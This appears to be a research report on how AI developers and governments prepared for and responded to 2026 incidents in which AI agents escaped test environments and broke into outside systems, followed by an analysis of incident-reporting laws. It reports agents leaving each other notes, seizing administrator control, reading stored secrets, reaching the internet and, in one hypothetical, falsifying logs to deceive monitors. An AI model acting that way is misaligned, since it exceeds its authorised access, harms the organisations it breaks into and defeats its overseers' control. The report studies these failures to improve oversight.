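The White House quickly set up an overseer. In mid-October 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force, had formally adopted its charter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The accord's four measures mention reports to the board but none to the government, a gap this instruction fills. That summer, before the instruction, AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

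The six signatories met the task force again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates they agreed on.

| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
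| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The White House's statement lists SpaceX among the six instead of xAI, the company Elon Musk had signed for. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the agreement is still nonbinding but that the meeting adds weight to it.

The dates improve on the 2023 commitments, most of which had no deadline. They also support Cato's claim about speed, since the companies agreed to them nine weeks after signing, far faster than PS-Prep started. In early December none of the deadlines had passed, so the agreement was evidence of what the companies intended, and it was too soon to calculate uptake.

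By February it should be clear how many of the six companies have hired an auditor, provided they say so publicly. It will be harder to tell whether the auditors are checking anything demanding, because each company's standards are internal and aren't due until a month after the auditors are to be hired. An auditor that helps write the standards might improve them, but would then be assessing its own work. The promise about the board committee is weaker still, because it commits a company only to aim to hold a meeting, which the company can do even if no meeting takes place.

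## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as a test of preparedness

AI agents are models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In 2026, agents that leading developers were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. The known harm fell far short of a catastrophe, but the break-ins tested how well the developers could detect, contain and report an incident. The developers had no advance notice and no simplified scenario, unlike participants in many exercises near nuclear plants.

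### When developers found out and whom they told

The best-documented case began while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. Agents escaped from an isolated test environment through flaws in an internal software store and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Earlier, on 18 June, another OpenAI agent had bypassed the blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending.

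Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The evidence for a similar incident at Google is much weaker. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news item on the Medicare case, says that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's breaches began in April. The two stories are so similar that the site may have confused Google with Anthropic.

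| Case | Break-in | Discovery by the developer | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July, by Anthropic |
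| Google: three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta had delayed the release of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. This case is not in the table because it is about a release.

Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems, and OpenAI later traced the attack to its own agents. OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in itself. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the break-in might have gone unnoticed if OpenAI had not found it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI told Hugging Face nine days after the attack on its systems began, but took 84 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare break-in.

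These two cases can be studied in detail because OpenAI published a log of the first, and a senator's request led the Australian government to release almost 100 pages of messages about the second. The dates for Anthropic and Google are too sparse to judge how quickly either company responded.

### Four warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. The agents began leaving one another notes in the software store on 12 May, 60 days before the break-in. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes what staff noticed and how they responded.

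| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using the shared notes and reaching the internet without permission | In early July the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the notes or see why they mattered |
| 27 June | Something was scanning the internal network, and responders traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
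| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of the software store, which had crashed the night before | Staff shut the store down, rebuilt it with fixes and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual activity on internal accounts | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

Staff responded vigorously on 5 July, but the rebuilt store kept agents off the internet for only about two days. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet through it again. Staff had closed the routes they knew about and then restarted tests with agents that kept looking for others.

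During the delay on 19 July between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests, agents also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of models, but staff then found another copy, which they shut down on 29 July.

OpenAI did much better at notifying the victim. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July and contacted the company that day. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face's announcement made the connection easier to see, but OpenAI would probably have identified the company from the credentials anyway.

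### The plans OpenAI already had

Besides its safety framework, OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, staff on call, an internal group of safety leaders and a board committee that oversaw safety. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the staff who let the test continue on 27 June broke any company rules.

The plan itself seems to have been the weaker part. OpenAI now says agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so it is specifying which behaviours must trigger escalation, which teams must respond and who may pause a test. Somani and colleagues had asked developers for escalation protocols in July 2025, a year before the attack.

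OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. The company used automated systems to read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had concentrated on models that helped its staff write code. After the attack, it extended this monitoring to training and tests. The new system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

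OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That may be true, but the company made this estimate after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. On 27 June, staff had an alert and traced it to the right test, but they let the test run. The instruction to pause may therefore prove more valuable than the additional monitoring.

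Outside evidence on these decisions is limited. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, learned in six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the three earlier warnings and the response of 19 July. The investigators also focused on the agents' behaviour rather than staff decisions, so the public depends largely on OpenAI to explain those decisions.

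METR later called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff, read complete records and run the models themselves.

### How Australia learned about Medicare

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing billions of past test and training runs and found the Medicare break-in. The agent's access had gone undetected for up to 55 days. OpenAI then took another 29 days to notify the government, about a third of the total delay.

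Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from the released messages. At 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email until the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

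The government was also poorly prepared to pass the news on. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident only on 19 September, nine days after the email. Even then, an aide to the responsible minister had to ask whether the agency had contacted the institute.

OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Checking first can prevent a false alarm, which could make an agency shut down a service for nothing, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning that listed what it had yet to confirm. Kwon accepted this at the hearing on 6 October, telling the committee that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)).

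Kwon's evidence also suggests that OpenAI had no settled procedure for telling victims. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he says that the company had been trying to set a standard for what it does voluntarily, and that staff had treated the break-in as a technical matter to raise with their technical counterparts. OpenAI now intends to notify affected organisations even before it fully understands what happened.

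OpenAI soon had a chance to apply the new policy. In the week before the hearing, it alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. That is far quicker than 29 days, but it is one case, and the company knew that Australian politicians were about to question it.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused training twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, for the latest models it intended to release, while some other research continued. OpenAI described this pause as carrying out its commitment to slow or stop work that it could not make safe enough. The pause was far shorter than the one Anthropic had feared when it withdrew its own promise, but it shows that a voluntary commitment can sometimes delay a company's work.

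The August safeguards did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. Before restarting on 1 October, it ran a test close to a demanding exercise, in which teams of agents tried to break out of the strengthened environment. Some escaped and reached the live internet, according to the company's account in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the faults they had exploited and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors.

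The exercise was more informative than most of the nuclear ones because it produced failures, and staff corrected them before work resumed. However, OpenAI designed the exercise and judged the result. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had separately found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but on 22 October the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes.

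The controls that OpenAI announced in August also add an average of 20 per cent to the computing needed for some parts of training, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. Around the time of the Australian hearing, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review of past activity, a rate that would exceed $180m over a full year. By late October, the review had led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

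Anthropic also paused some work. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. This is hard to count as a lasting change, since the company could later release the same work under another name.

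### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The most unusual change was letting outsiders work inside the companies. Before the incidents, outside evaluators often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research evaluates AI models and would benefit from more access to them, but the model that did most of the hacking was never meant for release, which supports its argument.

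In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. About a month later, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They do not have access to customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but may require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

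Few evaluators have that much freedom. Anthropic gives the biosecurity organisation SecureBio less information and must approve what SecureBio publishes. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over publication, and that the companies choose their own evaluators.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour. METR will assess both alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and the monitoring of a large training run. Goodfire will analyse models during training.

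Altman had promised assessors "employee-like access", but these arrangements give them less. The researcher Sydney Von Arx says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Those messages might reveal a worry that never reached a formal report, like the team's observation in May. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

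By the start of December, the two pauses were over and the more durable changes were still young.

| Change | Began | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in training models for release | August | Over after two weeks |
| OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models | 20 September | Over since 1 October |
| OpenAI's tighter isolation and monitoring | July to October | Part of the conditions for restarting training; METR and Redwood had not verified fixes in October |
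| OpenAI's policy of notifying victims early | By October | One known early use, in New South Wales |
| METR's access to Anthropic | October | Under way |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI | November | Under way as temporary pilots |

### Whether incidents moved the companies more than advice

Before July, OpenAI had received relevant advice from the RAND report and from METR, which assessed the risks of agents inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in February and March 2026 (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). Yet OpenAI extended monitoring to its research tests and defined its triggers for escalation only after the attack. A company acting on METR's assessment might not have finished in the few months before the attack. But RAND's recommendations had been public for a year, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for not having acted on them sooner.

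But an incident alone did not guarantee a strong response. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal system, and they resumed hacking tests two days later. After the agents attacked another company and the attack became public, OpenAI shut down an entire family of models. The later attack was more serious, which explains some of the difference, but outside victims and publicity probably explain much of the rest.

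OpenAI's response to the September escape suggests that it had learned from earlier incidents. It stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, although the model that escaped had gained only limited internet access. In July it had reacted much less strongly to what looks like a worse breach. But by September the company was also under political pressure, and the Australian government knew about the Medicare break-in.

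Explanations other than the attack are more plausible for some changes than for others. The July shutdown of the responsible models came so soon after the attack was discovered that the attack was almost certainly the main cause. The August pause had at least two causes, since OpenAI also cited the critical cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework when it explained the pause. The framework may have made the company more cautious than the attack alone would have.

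New legal duties could explain part of the greater openness. But California's law had applied since January, so it alone does not explain why OpenAI's behaviour changed in July. Companies may have taken the law more seriously once they had an incident that officials might investigate.

Investigations are harder to rule out as a cause. Reuters reported on 30 September that the FTC was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and Axios reported that this had started before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. California's lawsuit against OpenAI came too late to explain the earlier changes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, in the week OpenAI announced its assessors. OpenAI must have been negotiating the agreements before then, though it may have expected legal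 trouble.

The assessors also came after a rival's pledge and the September accord, which OpenAI cited as a reason for admitting them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme partly because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run it. No law required it, but a public promise, a competitor's example and a signed accord made it awkward for OpenAI to do nothing.

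The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may pay more for a company that looks well governed, but they also dislike delayed products. The planned sale could therefore encourage OpenAI to admit assessors but make it reluctant to pause training.

Comparing companies would be more informative. If Google and Meta adopted similar monitoring at about the same time without having had a comparable incident, publicity, law or competition would explain more of the change. If only OpenAI and Anthropic adopted it, their own incidents would be the more likely cause.

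### How long the effect may last

Research on other disasters suggests that attention fades within years, and that it lasts longer where somebody has a reason to keep raising the subject. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, the economist Justin Gallagher (2014) found that the number of American flood insurance policies rose by about 9 per cent in the year after a flood and returned to its earlier level within about a decade. In places that had not flooded but received the same television news, the rise was about a third as large. If AI companies react similarly, an incident at one developer will lead its competitors to prepare more, but much less than an incident of their own would.

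Companies can write the lessons of an incident into their procedures and still drift away from them. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) reports a cycle among drug companies, which focused on safety after a serious error and later shifted their attention back to other goals, such as developing new products. Frontier AI developers compete at least as fiercely to release new products, so they may shift their attention away from safety faster.

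*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compared several kinds of disaster in the United States and found that governments act more readily after a disaster when experts already have a proposal and an organised group to promote it. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed a major law on oil pollution 17 months later. Earthquakes produced more reform than hurricanes, partly because a committed community of scientists and engineers pressed for earthquake reform. AI safety has such a community, and its members had argued for embedded evaluators before the incidents made the companies willing to accept evaluators.

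Birkland (2009) argued in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that many of the reports organisations publish after disasters exist mainly to show that somebody has done something, and that organisations then ignore them. OpenAI's report is better in some respects, because the company admits specific mistakes and sets time limits that outsiders could check if they had access to the records. But several of the remedies were still in development when the report appeared.

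Less than five months passed between the Hugging Face attack and the start of December, so it is too early to see the kind of decline that these studies describe. New incidents may also keep attention high, as the September escape did. The extra computing and the 30-minute rule will remain a burden either way, and each month without trouble will make them look less necessary to managers who want to train models faster. An early sign will be whether OpenAI invites its first assessors back when their assessments end. Transluce's six weeks should finish around the new year and Apollo Research's four months in March.

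## Laws that require AI developers to prepare for and report incidents

Since 2025, governments have turned some of AI developers' voluntary promises into legal duties. The European Union and California already require the largest developers to have a safety framework and to report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect in stages starting in January 2027. China has added AI to its national emergency plan, but most of its detailed guidance for AI companies is not binding.

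### What the four laws require

The American laws all follow the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier, stronger bill, SB 1047, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to describe what they do.

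SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies that also had revenue above $500m in the previous year count as large developers and must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights and the response to critical safety incidents. Each large developer decides what its framework says but must then follow it. It must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This requirement could be very important, because the model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face was never meant for release.

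New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires almost the same framework as SB 53 but gives companies much less time to report an incident. A large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the cost of administering the law to operate a frontier model in the state.

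The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law in 2026. It copies most of the other two laws but adds a yearly independent audit, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the first such requirement in any state. A developer cannot easily avoid these laws by moving because, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, they apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can use. Only a few models now exceed the computing threshold, but Crowell & Moring cites a projection that about 30 will by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

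The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

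| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statements in 2027, framework and audits in 2028 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| Who must have a plan | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500m | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk |
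| Required plan | Published framework that covers incident response | Same, but described "in detail" | Same as California | Safety and security framework, which the company notifies to the EU's AI Office |
| Reportable incidents | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same four kinds | Same four kinds | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, property or rights, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
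| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Outside check on the plan | None required | None required | Yearly audit of compliance | The AI Office can demand information and test models |

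In all three states, smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but only large developers can be penalized for failing to do so.

### Who must hear about a break-in

The three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident. At least one of four things must have happened:

- someone gained access to a model's weights, changed them or stole them, and this led to death or bodily injury
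- a catastrophic risk came true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of damage, from a single incident
- people lost control of a model and it caused death or bodily injury
- a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe

Suppose all four laws are in force, and at 9 am on Monday 10 January 2028 a large developer discovers that an agent it was testing has entered another company's computer system. The agent's actions determine whom the developer must tell.

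| What happened | California | New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent copied files but deceived nobody and hurt nobody | Probably no report | Probably no report | AI Office by 15 January, if the breach counts as serious |
| The agent also falsified its logs to deceive the developer's monitors, showing a materially greater risk of catastrophe | Office of Emergency Services by 25 January | State officials by 9 am on 13 January | Same as above |
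| The agent disabled equipment at a hospital, injured a patient and left others in danger | A suitable public authority by 9 am on 11 January, and the Office of Emergency Services by 25 January | A suitable public authority by 9 am on 11 January, and state officials by 9 am on 13 January | AI Office by 12 January if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, otherwise by 15 January if the breach counts as serious |

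The first row resembles the attack on Hugging Face, which caused no known physical injury. Whether a developer would have to report such an attack to an American state depends mainly on whether its agents had deceived the developer, which lawyers could dispute. A developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights until somebody is hurt, even though the thief could use the model to develop a weapon.

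The 24-hour rule has a similar gap. It covers critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger to life, so read literally, it applies only to events that already fit one of the four definitions. If the agent had disabled the hospital's equipment but nobody had yet been injured, the rule might not apply, even though a warning would be most useful then. A court might read the law more broadly, and most developers would presumably call the hospital anyway.

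One reason to keep the definition narrow is that a small state office might miss the serious cases if developers reported every unauthorised connection. But nuclear operators must report even minor emergencies within 15 minutes. A short message about a minor incident is little burden if the recipient knows how to sort it.

The EU rules would probably cover more break-ins, but their scope is also uncertain. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies up to five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* describes the criteria for reporting serious incidents as unclear, which leaves companies some discretion. After the first report, a company must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days, according to the Future of Life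 Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

In New York and Illinois, the reporting period begins when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, whereas in California it begins when the developer discovers the incident. The New York and Illinois wording makes it harder to delay a report because an investigation is continuing, the reason OpenAI gave for its slow notice to Australia. Reporting deadlines do not, however, shorten the time it takes to detect an agent.

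These rules require developers to report incidents to officials. None of the three state laws requires a developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered, though laws on personal data may require that in some cases. Where they don't, a developer could report on time to every authority in the table without the victim being told.

### Plans that nobody has to rehearse

None of the four laws requires a developer to practice its response to an incident. The American laws require a company to write a document and follow it, so a company can satisfy them with an untested plan like those near many nuclear plants in the 1970s. If the document promises a yearly drill, skipping the drill breaks the law, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to promise one.

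The EU code goes further by requiring a company to decide who is responsible for managing risks, give those people adequate staff, money and computing power, and promote what the code calls a healthy risk culture. The security measures include having experts try to break through the company's defences. These tests can reveal weaknesses, but they do not rehearse what managers would do after an AI agent had escaped.

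The code also calls for companies to keep records before an incident occurs. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that evidence of what led to an incident is often scattered and may be overwritten before the company notices the problem. Good records help staff trace the cause and find other victims. OpenAI, for example, could find the Medicare break-in only because it still had records of old test and training runs.

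The state laws do not require emergency training. The closest requirement is in California and Illinois, where developers must tell employees who manage serious risks about their whistleblower rights. CalMatters (2025) describes these protections as a way for staff to warn the public if things go wrong. They could be valuable, since the nuclear regulator learned about the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom from an informant. However, late amendments to California's bill removed contractors from the protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York's law has no whistleblower protections, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

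Large AI developers are less constrained by money than chemical planning committees were, because a company with more than $500m of revenue can afford a drill. The public bodies that would have to respond may not have enough money to prepare. A 24-hour warning might go to a police force that has never dealt with an AI incident, and none of the state laws provides money or training for that force. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, but not for preparing emergency services.

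The EU is also short of staff. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office to expand its safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They warned that staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to track new developments in AI.

### Audits and fines

A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required developers to undergo yearly outside audits of whether they followed their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the audits would begin in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the audits, but Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement that starts in 2028.

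The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any important failures and assess the developer's internal controls. This assessment includes whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough power to carry it out. Asking this would have been useful at OpenAI before June 2026, when on-call staff let a hacking test continue. An auditor could also compare how staff handled a real incident with what the developer promised in its framework, but does not have to simulate an incident.

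The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as under the White House accord, but Illinois adds some protections. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a copy of the report within 30 days, with sensitive parts removed. These rules make it harder to buy a favourable report, but they do less to address a framework so vague that almost any company could comply with it.

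Fines in the three states are too small to change the behaviour of a company motivated only by money. In the earlier drill example, the company lost $4.4m a year by running drills that were worthwhile for society. Even if its framework promised those drills and the state was certain to catch it cancelling them, a $1m fine would be cheaper than running them.

California's late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m. New York's amendment cut its maximum from $10m to $1m for a first violation and from $30m to $3m for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. With a $10m fine, the company in the example would have kept up its drills if it expected the state to catch it at least 44 per cent of the time. The EU's maximum penalty is much higher for a large company, and would be €600m on a turnover of €20bn.

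A state could still make neglect expensive by treating each failure as a separate violation, and a public lawsuit can harm a company more than the fine. New York's office can also write further rules. It may ask companies for their plans and protocols, and for information about what happened after an incident. It could perhaps use its rulemaking power to ask whether a company has ever tested its plan, so that careless companies would at least face the embarrassment of disclosing that they had not.

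### China's emergency planning

China approaches AI incidents through a system built for all kinds of disasters. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI, though the listing itself does not specify what developers must do.

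TC260, a national standards committee, issued more detailed guidelines in September 2025. The guidelines sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend measures for all four phases: preparing in advance, monitoring services continuously, acting quickly and assessing the response afterwards. They describe preparedness more fully than any of the American laws do, but companies are not required to follow them.

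Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI regulation deals mostly with content and ordinary security rather than catastrophic risks. Since August 2023, companies whose publicly available AI services can influence opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They must show, among other things, that a model upholds "core socialist values" and avoids discrimination. Zhang and colleagues think officials could extend these assessments to catastrophic risks. They also propose regular discussion exercises based on past incidents and near misses, so that staff remember what to do.

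If the agent in the earlier example had entered a network in China, general cybersecurity rules could require the network's operator to report a serious incident within hours. That would put the duty on the victim, who may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

Chinese officials have shown that they can act quickly without a law specific to frontier models. In early 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through technology companies and local governments. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national computer emergency team had warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. The episode is evidence that the government can respond capably to a fairly mild danger, but it provides little information about whether Chinese developers have prepared for a severe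 one.

### Early evidence of effect

Most of the evidence that would show whether the laws work is confidential. California accepts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments through an online portal, which Cal OES describes on its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The page does not give the number of reports received, and the law exempts the reports from public records requests. California's first yearly summary is due from 1 January 2027, New York's is due a year later, and Illinois's is due by January 2029.

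Even these summaries may be hard to interpret, because the states will combine the figures and remove companies' names. A low number of reports could mean that few incidents happened, that few met the narrow definition, or that companies failed to report them. The summaries would be more useful if the states also published how many reports came from the public, who can use the same system, and how many of those described incidents the developer had already reported.

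Counting published frameworks doesn't reveal much about the effect of SB 53 either, because the major developers had already adopted the practice voluntarily, according to the law's preamble, and METR had found 12 companies with frameworks before the law took effect. The Seoul signatories that had no framework would be more informative, but some of them may fall below the law's revenue or computing threshold, in which case they don't have to publish one.

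In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the law. It covered the company's response to safety incidents, though much of it described existing practice. Two months later, Anthropic removed its promise to pause from its main safety policy. SB 53 would allow a similar change to a legally required framework, because a company may rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

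In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and disagreed with the group's reading of the framework. Before 2026, such a dispute would have put only the company's reputation at stake, but under SB 53 the state's attorney general could sue the company over it.

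California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents. If a court treated each one as a separate violation of SB 53 and imposed the maximum fine, the total would be $80m. The state sued in mid-November, and as of December it was too early to know whether the allegations would succeed or how judges would interpret the law.

Mistral and most of the leading American developers signed the European code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting incidents involving systemic-risk models, which would make reports more consistent, according to MLex (2025). The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information or order a model's recall until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*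 (2025).

Four months is a short time to judge the EU's enforcement. The Commission does not have to publish its requests for information or the incident reports it receives, and it must give a company a chance to respond before imposing a fine. Companies could therefore have improved their preparations or ignored the rules without outsiders seeing much evidence of it.

### Federal attempts to override the states

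Some companies and federal politicians want to replace the state laws with a single national policy. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order generally cannot cancel a state law. Zhang and colleagues point out that doing so would normally take an act of Congress. New York and Illinois completed their laws after the order.

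A single rule would save companies some work and might prevent contradictory demands. The case for one is weaker for the California, New York and Illinois laws than for AI regulation in general, because their central requirements are so similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois adopted substantially the same core requirements as the other two states. A developer that already meets New York's 72-hour deadline will rarely have trouble meeting California's 15-day deadline. The main extra burden is Illinois's audit requirement.

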